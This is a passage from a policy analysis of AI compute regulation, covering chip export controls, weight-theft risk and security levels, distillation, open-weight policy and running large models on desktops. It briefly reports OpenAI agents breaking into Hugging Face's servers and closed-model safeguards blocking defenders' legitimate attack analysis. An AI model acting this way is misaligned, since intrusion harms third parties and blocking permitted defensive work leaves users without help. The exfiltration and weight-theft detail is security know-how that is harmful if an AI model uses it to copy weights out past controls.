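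Even sites much larger than Rahman's are hard to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellite surveillance is reliable only for sites of about 10 megawatts or more, roughly 10,000 H100s. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. If an agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search only for chips that already existed when it began. An agreement that covered only training hardware would exempt new inference hardware, so any of it that could help with training would add to the untracked stock every year.

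### The H20 and American export rules

The United States has used distinctions of this sort to control chip exports to China since 2022. The first rules applied to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links. An analysis quoted by Reuel and colleagues found that the A800 could still do complex AI work. The chip was a top seller in China until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023.

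The new rules relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and higher memory bandwidth. This made it a poor training chip for its price but a very good inference chip. Its low arithmetic speed kept it outside the controls until April 2025, when the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and on chips with comparable memory or link bandwidth. That summer, the government agreed to grant licences.

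Policy then moved further from distinguishing the two uses. In January 2026 the US began considering licences for the H200, a powerful training chip, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing, checks on buyers and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the American volume. None of them depended on whether the buyer would train models or run them. As of November 2026, American rules still allowed vetted Chinese firms to buy the H20 and H200, but not the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping both permitted chips. It had previously sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in a single quarter.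 Beijing also restricts imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Two days later a new American rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count together, which partly addresses distributed training. The limit still leaves room for a serious project, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could match Trinity Large's pre-training in about 51 days.

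The rule counts the computing power a customer can access, whatever the customer does with it, and exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a further provision that requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for entities in the listed countries. After four years of revising the line between training chips and inference chips, the government had largely stopped trying to separate them and was regulating how much compute a customer could use and who the customer was.

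Chips also got past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Rahman's 625-site network would need the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. The Indian Express mentions a study of leading Chinese open-weight models that found numerical patterns suggesting their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This is weaker evidence of smuggling, because a developer could have rented such chips abroad before the November rule.

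### Where a legal line could hold

A rule based on chip type cannot separate GPUs used for training from GPUs used for inference. An authority would have to register large clusters regardless of their owners' stated purpose, as MIRI proposes, and that would also bring a great deal of inference under control.

Digital inference accelerators could be exempt if they stayed within combined limits on precision, memory and link speed. These limits would keep the exempt chips inefficient for pre-training, at least until designers and programmers adapted. The A800 and H20 show how quickly a manufacturer can design around such limits. The limits would also do little to control reinforcement learning, because exempt machines would generate much of the training material. The authority would have to either accept this or count those machines.

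Analog and photonic chips could be exempt for now without much risk, as long as the exemption depends on how fast and how precisely an owner can rewrite the weights. Only hard-wired chips could be exempt permanently, because changing the model requires making a new chip. Even then, the exemption would only guarantee that the chip cannot train its own model. It would not limit what the model already in the chip can do.

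## Why the regime depends on keeping weights from being stolen

A training trigger relies on weights staying with people who answer to the regulator (premise 3), because the duties to report, test and guard a dangerous model all fall on its developer. Someone who steals the weights has none of these duties. Publishing weights or imitating a model from its outputs can also put a capability out of the regulator's reach, but theft remains a threat even when the developer is careful and obeys the law.

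### What a thief gets

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights because they combine everything that went into training. A rival building the same model from scratch needs the chips, data and methods, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A thief would avoid that cost and pay only to run the model, which RAND estimates cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

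A thief can also remove a model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, but may not need to. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around mid-2026, developers keep versions of their models without safeguards for research and testing, and some that they have fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. A model stolen from inside the company could therefore be more dangerous than the one the public uses.

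Stolen access to a model is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In 2026 criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models on them, leaving the victims with bills of up to $1 million. One service that resold such access had several outages. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) attributes these to victims finding the break-ins and revoking the keys. Ordinary weights have no key to revoke, although a developer might prevent some stolen copies from running by locking them to approved chips.

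Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that training methods can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. A regime that controls training clusters can still catch someone who steals a method, because they have to train a model to use it, whereas someone who steals weights doesn't need a training cluster.

The thief needs hardware to run the model, which makes premise 5 relevant. But this doesn't stop a state that has its own data centres, and states are the hardest attackers to keep out.

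### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of losing a dangerous model's weights in any one year, and that no theft makes another more or less likely. Over n developer-years, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Five developers working for five years make 25 developer-years. The values of p in the table are hypothetical, since nobody has a good estimate of the real value.

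| Yearly chance of theft per developer | 5 developer-years | 25 developer-years | 50 developer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 92% |

If ten companies each had only a 1% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be 39%. To keep that chance below 10%, each company would have to hold its yearly risk to about 0.2%.

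In practice, the risks of theft are not independent, because developers use many of the same chips, cloud providers and software packages, and one flaw can expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, thieves would always steal from all five developers or from none. Five years would then give 5 independent chances of theft instead of 25. A yearly risk of 5% would mean a 23% chance of at least one theft instead of 72%, although any theft would take the models of all five companies.

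The risk of theft also changes over time. One theft may frighten other developers into improving their security, while better models attract more determined thieves. RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation was to succeed, but RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises if many groups try.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, with each class able to do everything the one below it can. For each class, it defined a security level (SL), the protection a developer would need to withstand those attackers.

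| Level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of its attackers. The experts also agreed much more about what criminals could do than about what states could.

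SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority a state places on stealing the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes a top-priority operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A model that could automate AI research might well be worth that much to a rival government.

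### What the SL5 standard would require

The standard is a preliminary draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its main requirements are:

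- The network for training and internal use of the protected models has no connection to outside networks.
- Computers with direct access to the weights sit in a separate enclave within that network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed.
- A physical limit restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices.
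- AI chips decrypt the weights only inside the chip itself, and refuse to run unauthorised code.
- Staff go through vetting at one of five levels. Two authorised people must be present in the most sensitive areas, and two must approve any critical operation on the weights.

Some of this is beyond what companies can buy today. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers generally don't design against physical attack.

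The single-building rule would also make it hard to spread training across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible, and speculate that reinforcement learning could instead combine updates once a day by moving storage devices between sites. The rule would suit a regulator of training, because a developer that keeps its weights in one heavily guarded building is easy to inspect. The secret networks in Rahman's simulations would be nearly impossible to run under these rules.

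A bigger problem is that the standard suits a company using its best model for its own research much better than one selling it to the public, because customers have to reach a commercial model over the internet. In 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. A trigger regime has to protect both the models that companies sell and the ones they keep for themselves.

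### What companies promise and what outsiders estimate

In their published safety policies, companies promise more security as models become more capable. In 2025 Anthropic said it had met a standard meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for future models that could largely automate AI research. OpenAI promises extra protection for models with what it calls Critical capability, even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the details of such extra measures as vague or missing.

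Companies also disclose some of the defences they have installed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that lets only approved programs run, and limits on outgoing data. Both resemble SL4 requirements, although Anthropic enforces the data limits through its network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A company can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL4, since an attacker will look for whatever the company hasn't protected.

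Outsiders have estimated developers' overall security level. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some others well behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate comes from a published inspection, and Thiergart says hers is personal. If these estimates are about right, the leading companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but not a determined state.

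### Slowing the data down

Weights are enormous compared with the text that a model sends to its users. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits a second can carry around 300,000 tokens a second, as much as 300 servers would produce at 1,000 tokens each. A developer can therefore put a tight limit on the data leaving those servers without slowing the service. The same limit makes copying the weights very slow:

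| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 780 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| The same model, 4-bit | 0.39 TB | 52 minutes | 3.6 days |
| Model with 30 billion parameters, 4-bit | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |

The limit has to apply to each small group of servers. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of text, more than twice the size of the largest file in the table, so a limit on the company's total traffic that allowed this output would also be high enough to let a thief copy out any of those files.

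Slowing a theft to fourteen days helps only if somebody notices it in time. RAND reports that most of the advanced hacking groups, many of them working for states, stay inside the systems they break into for years before anyone discovers them. Even at one megabit a second, the largest copy would take under five months to transfer. Developers therefore need alarms for unusual traffic as well as a limit on transfer speed. They also need the rules on staff and storage devices, because 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive that someone could carry out of the building.

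Smaller models weaken this defence considerably. RAND counted on frontier models being large and growing, which would make them easier to guard. But companies now have strong commercial reasons to quantize their models or offer smaller ones that reason for longer. If the 16-bit version of a model is well guarded but a slightly worse 4-bit version runs on hundreds of ordinary servers, a thief will target the 4-bit version.

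A regime that controls only training compute would probably increase the risk of weight theft. Developers benefit from making models that fit on cheap, unregulated inference hardware, and those models are the quickest to steal.

### The public record

RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked and could not be recalled, a Meta model in 2023, and possibly a second, a Mistral model in early 2024. The Reuters reporter Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights are publicly known even now, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs.

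The best-known recent breach involved Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day of its release, through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. There is no report that the group copied the weights, and with access alone it could use the model only while the model ran on computers that someone else controlled. The incident is still worrying for a trigger regime, because a regulator that inspects only the developer's own buildings would miss a weakness at a contractor.

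The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, and a state that has them has good reason to keep quiet. Even a record with no thefts would prove little so far, because if each developer faced a 5% risk per year, there would still be a 28% chance of no thefts in 25 developer-years.

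In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with China, questioned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the security of their weights. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach the weights, and asked the companies to describe their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no answer appears to have become public by the start of December.

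As a member of the minority party, Khanna could ask for the information but not compel anyone to provide it. That may soon change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate.

### Could a company keep out a state?

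Security specialists disagree about whether a company could protect its weights from a state without crippling its research. Optimists point out that weights are easier to protect than most secrets, because researchers use them constantly but seldom need to read the whole file. RAND therefore suggests interfaces that let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. The draft SL5 standard similarly applies its strictest rules inside the enclaves and lets researchers test new code more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the effort was about three years late but could still succeed, and that it would at least make theft far more expensive.

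One reason to doubt that AI companies can keep their weights from being stolen is that organisations that took security very seriously have still been breached. RAND's list of severe breaches includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. AI companies would have to do better than these while competing to release new models every few months. They also employ many foreign researchers whom they couldn't easily replace, and Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry. She also thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The SL5 draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

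Much of this burden comes from protecting know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting training methods to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because methods are in people's heads, messages and documents. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. A trigger regime could skip much of this and concentrate on the weights, since anyone who steals a method still needs a cluster to train a model. But its compute threshold would lose effectiveness faster, because stolen methods let other people train equally capable models with less compute.

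Competition is another obstacle, because a company that adopts SL5 alone slows itself down while its rivals do not. A government could remove this disadvantage, at least within its own borders, by imposing the same security rules on every developer above the trigger. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

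A few developers could probably protect a small number of internal models against most state operations if they accepted slower work and got government help. Protecting a model that serves millions of people from many data centres looks much harder, and nobody has publicly shown that it can be done. Even protecting the internal models will take until 2028 or 2029 on the task force's schedule, so any dangerous model that a trigger allows before then will depend on weaker defences.

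## Published weights and copying through outputs

A capable model can get beyond a regulator's reach without being stolen. If a developer publishes the weights, premise 3 no longer holds. Distillation gets around the premise by copying much of what the model can do into someone else's model, while the original weights stay where they are.

### How far published models trail closed ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

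The average lag depends on how Epoch defines "not significantly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of those estimates. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. This was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by the stricter rule it was at least five months behind.

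Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and a model without enough public results gets no score, so the lag may not be measured against the best models that exist.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three periods and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began each period, using benchmarks suited to that period. They conclude that the catching-up time halves with each period. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after 8.5 months. In the current period of agent work, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2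 overtook GPT-5.2 after six.

Three periods are very little evidence for a trend, and Epoch's average moved slightly in the opposite direction, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

Rules triggered by a compute threshold can also miss a follower that needs less compute than the leader. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24 and scored 148.2, which is within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150.0. If both compute figures are about right, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-5, a closed model, but not Kimi K2.5.

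### Training on another model's answers

Distillation saves compute because a student model trains on a teacher model's finished answers. A model that learns to reason by reinforcement learning makes many failed attempts along the way, while a student with a good teacher skips the failures and imitates reasoning that works. The student's developer needs an account with the company that runs the teacher, a large number of prompts, and a base model to start from. Because of the base model, a distiller usually depends on somebody's training cluster, unlike someone who steals a model's weights.

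The extra training takes very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and gives the scores of student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The last column of the table gives the result of the training formula for 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

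| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Compute for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

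Epoch estimates that training the base model of the 14-billion-parameter student took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as the distillation. A limit on post-training would have to be extremely low to cover the distillation. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times what the distillation used. Epoch also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Training a model with GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters on all of them would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of MIRI's limit.

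When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, Aguirre proposes adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. This would catch such copying in principle, but the regulator would have to know which model was the teacher. The provider of a closed model may notice suspicious traffic, but if the teacher has open weights, the student's developer can run it privately on inference hardware, which a training-only regime doesn't monitor.

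The overall compute savings from distillation are less clear because they depend heavily on the test. In the Qwen experiments, Epoch found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Savings across a broad range of abilities seem smaller. Olmo 3, for instance, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

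These savings matter because many developers of open models have far less compute than their closed rivals. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch's essay offers a weak guess that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it. A student model much smaller than its teacher can't retain all of the teacher's knowledge, and it may do better on benchmarks than in actual use. Developers also still seem to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that can reason in many kinds of environment. And a company can withhold its best models from the public, which leaves rivals with weaker teachers.

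Distillation therefore helps a developer catch up much more than it helps one get ahead. That makes it a smaller problem for a government that wants to stay in the lead than for a regulator trying to stop a known capability from spreading.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier model* (2026) quotes his post. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was also formally investigating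 whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips. An official described talks about adding Moonshot to the department's trade blacklist as preliminary.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the accusations had no evidence behind them and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also complained that Washington was ignoring how quickly Chinese models had followed American ones and that some were already among the best in the world.

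The dates don't settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable into K3. Cloutier and colleagues' figures put Fable's release at around 9 June, only five weeks before K3's, and an American export order took Fable offline three days after its release. Moonshot would have had little time to collect Fable's answers, but distillation needs little text and can come late in training, so the short window doesn't rule it out.

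A short lag doesn't prove distillation either, because developers also copy one another's ideas. Epoch points out that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

The American government doesn't object to distillation itself. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Whether distillation is legitimate depends on where the text came from and what its owner allowed. Inspectors who watch only the training cluster would see the same computation in either case.

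### How the law treats published weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations anywhere in the world, according to JD Supra. Published weights were exempt, so a company needed a licence to send such a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for anyone to download. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, as part of the new restrictions on remote access to chips.

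On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time. The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself. If the weights had been published, Anthropic couldn't have switched off copies that other people were running.

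The rules for future American models are uncertain. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration still hadn't released its framework, which left it unclear which models needed approval. A rule against publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections either way.

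The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but its duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

### The July 2026 letter and the replies

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and American officials began to discuss restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, published in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that urged Washington not to prohibit open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and by 3 August there were more than 270. They included Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Arcee AI and the chip designer Groq. Many have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips or hosting for open models, though Google and OpenAI also sell closed models that compete with open ones.

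The letter makes an economic case and a security case for open weights. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and customers can keep their data private and avoid depending on a single supplier. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer has missed. They also argue that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

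In July, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing every model, because a closed provider could give vetted defenders a less restricted version.

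CBS News also reports a case that favours closed models. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, so it banned and reported their accounts. It could do this only because the model ran on servers it oversaw. People who run an open-weight model at home can remove its safeguards, and no developer can detect this.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.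 He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most about who gains from wide access. The signatories expect it to favour defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. The answer probably differs between fields, because a software company can fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Amodei would decide the question by testing models before release, the last point at which a regulator can prevent publication.

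Such tests would fit well into a trigger regime, because the authority could forbid publication of any model that failed, without regulating inference chips. The difficulty is jurisdiction, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

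Others took positions between a ban and an exemption. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says the industry campaign went too far, because open models should still be subject to the same risk-reduction duties as closed ones. The programmer who blogs as antirez considers open weights the least serious of AI's dangers. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, similar to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. If he is right, regulators should watch developers more closely, and a training trigger would help them do so, but this would not show that a dangerous model is safe to publish after training.

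### Whether restrictions push users out of sight

Opponents of restrictions also argue that people who lose access to one model will move to another that nobody supervises. An article in Just Security predicts that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. Another, in Tech Policy Press, warns that broad export controls may send developers to other jurisdictions and leave governments knowing less about where models go.

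In June 2026, one day after the export order that took Fable and Mythos offline, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised its borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare describes the GLM release as the market's reply to the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so Zhipu must have prepared it before the order was issued. The episode shows that people who lost access had alternatives. Finding out whether they switched would require usage figures from before and after the order, and some idea of how many of those who switched were people the government wanted to stop.

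Open models have many users. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Low prices could explain their popularity just as well as restrictions on closed models.

Users who switch from Claude to GLM-5.2 on Fireworks are still customers of a company that can keep records and close accounts, even if it checks less carefully. They are much harder to find if they download the weights and run them on unregistered hardware.

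The displacement argument is strongest for capabilities that open models already have, because blocking a closed model from providing them achieves little. When only closed models have a capability, users have no equal substitute until an open model catches up. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on open weights, puts that delay at about six months and describes it as time to prepare. During those months, restricting the closed model could still keep the capability from most people.

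## The hardware needed to run a frontier-scale model outside a data centre

Premise 5 of the case for controlling only training is that someone who has a model's weights can do little with them without a data centre. Measurements on desktop computers make this implausible for open-weight models near the frontier. Outsiders can't work out the hardware requirements of closed models in the same way, because companies don't disclose the size of their leading models. Epoch AI lists about two dozen closed models but gives a parameter count only for GPT-4, an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion. A stolen closed model might need either more or less hardware than the examples below.

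### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed

Memory capacity decides whether a machine can load a model at all:

memory ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. The working memory is mostly the cache of the text so far.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory, decides how fast the model writes. The processor has to fetch every active weight for each new token, so:

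writing speed ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Arithmetic speed decides how fast the model reads a prompt because, as in training, each weight the machine fetches serves many tokens at once.

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory but uses only some of them for each token. It therefore needs a lot of memory, but the memory doesn't have to be especially fast. High-end desktop computers offer roughly that combination.

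### GLM-5.2 on one desktop

Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M3 Ultra chip came with up to 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 819 GB a second. GLM-5.2 has 743 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter:

- Weights: 743 billion × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 372 GB.
- Data read per token: 40 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 20 GB.
- Ceiling on writing speed: 819 ÷ 20 ≈ 41 tokens a second.

The actual file for the quantized GLM-5.2 is 418 GB, according to Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026). That works out to 4.5 bits per parameter, because quantized files also store scaling factors and keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. By default the Mac reserves about a quarter of its memory for other uses, which leaves too little for the model, but the owner can change this with one command. The memory left once the model is loaded is enough for long documents. The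 developer avlp12, in *GLM 5.2 Alis MLX Dynamic 4.5bpw*, puts the working memory at about 48 GB per million tokens with an 8-bit cache, and estimates that the machine can comfortably handle 500,000 tokens.

Pinggy, which sells remote access to home computers, gives a writing speed of 17.7 tokens a second and credits it to oMLX, a database of results from Mac owners. Other measurements suggest this is slightly high but realistic. oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本* lists 17.1 for the earlier GLM-5, which is the same size. For GLM-5.2 itself, avlp12 measured 16.3, inferencerlabs' *GLM 5.2 MLX Q4i* reports 15.8, and *Benchmarks on M3 Ultra 512GB (oMLX v0.5.1)* reports about 15. All of these speeds are faster than most people read.

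At 17.7 tokens a second, the Mac reaches only 43% of the theoretical ceiling. Some of the shortfall comes from the parts of the model stored at more than 4 bits. The machine also has to read the cache, and in each layer it can't start fetching experts until the router has chosen them. The formula is closer to measured speeds for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. It gives a ceiling of 4 tokens a second for the 405-billion-parameter Llama on the same Mac, and Pinggy quotes a measured 2.9. GLM-5.2 is nearly twice the size of Llama but runs six times as fast because it is a mixture of experts.

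Software can make a model slightly faster on the same bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a small extra component drafts the next few tokens and the full model checks them together, so one pass through the weights can yield several tokens. This raised avlp12's speed from 16.3 to about 19 tokens a second without changing the output, but the gain disappeared once the text was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

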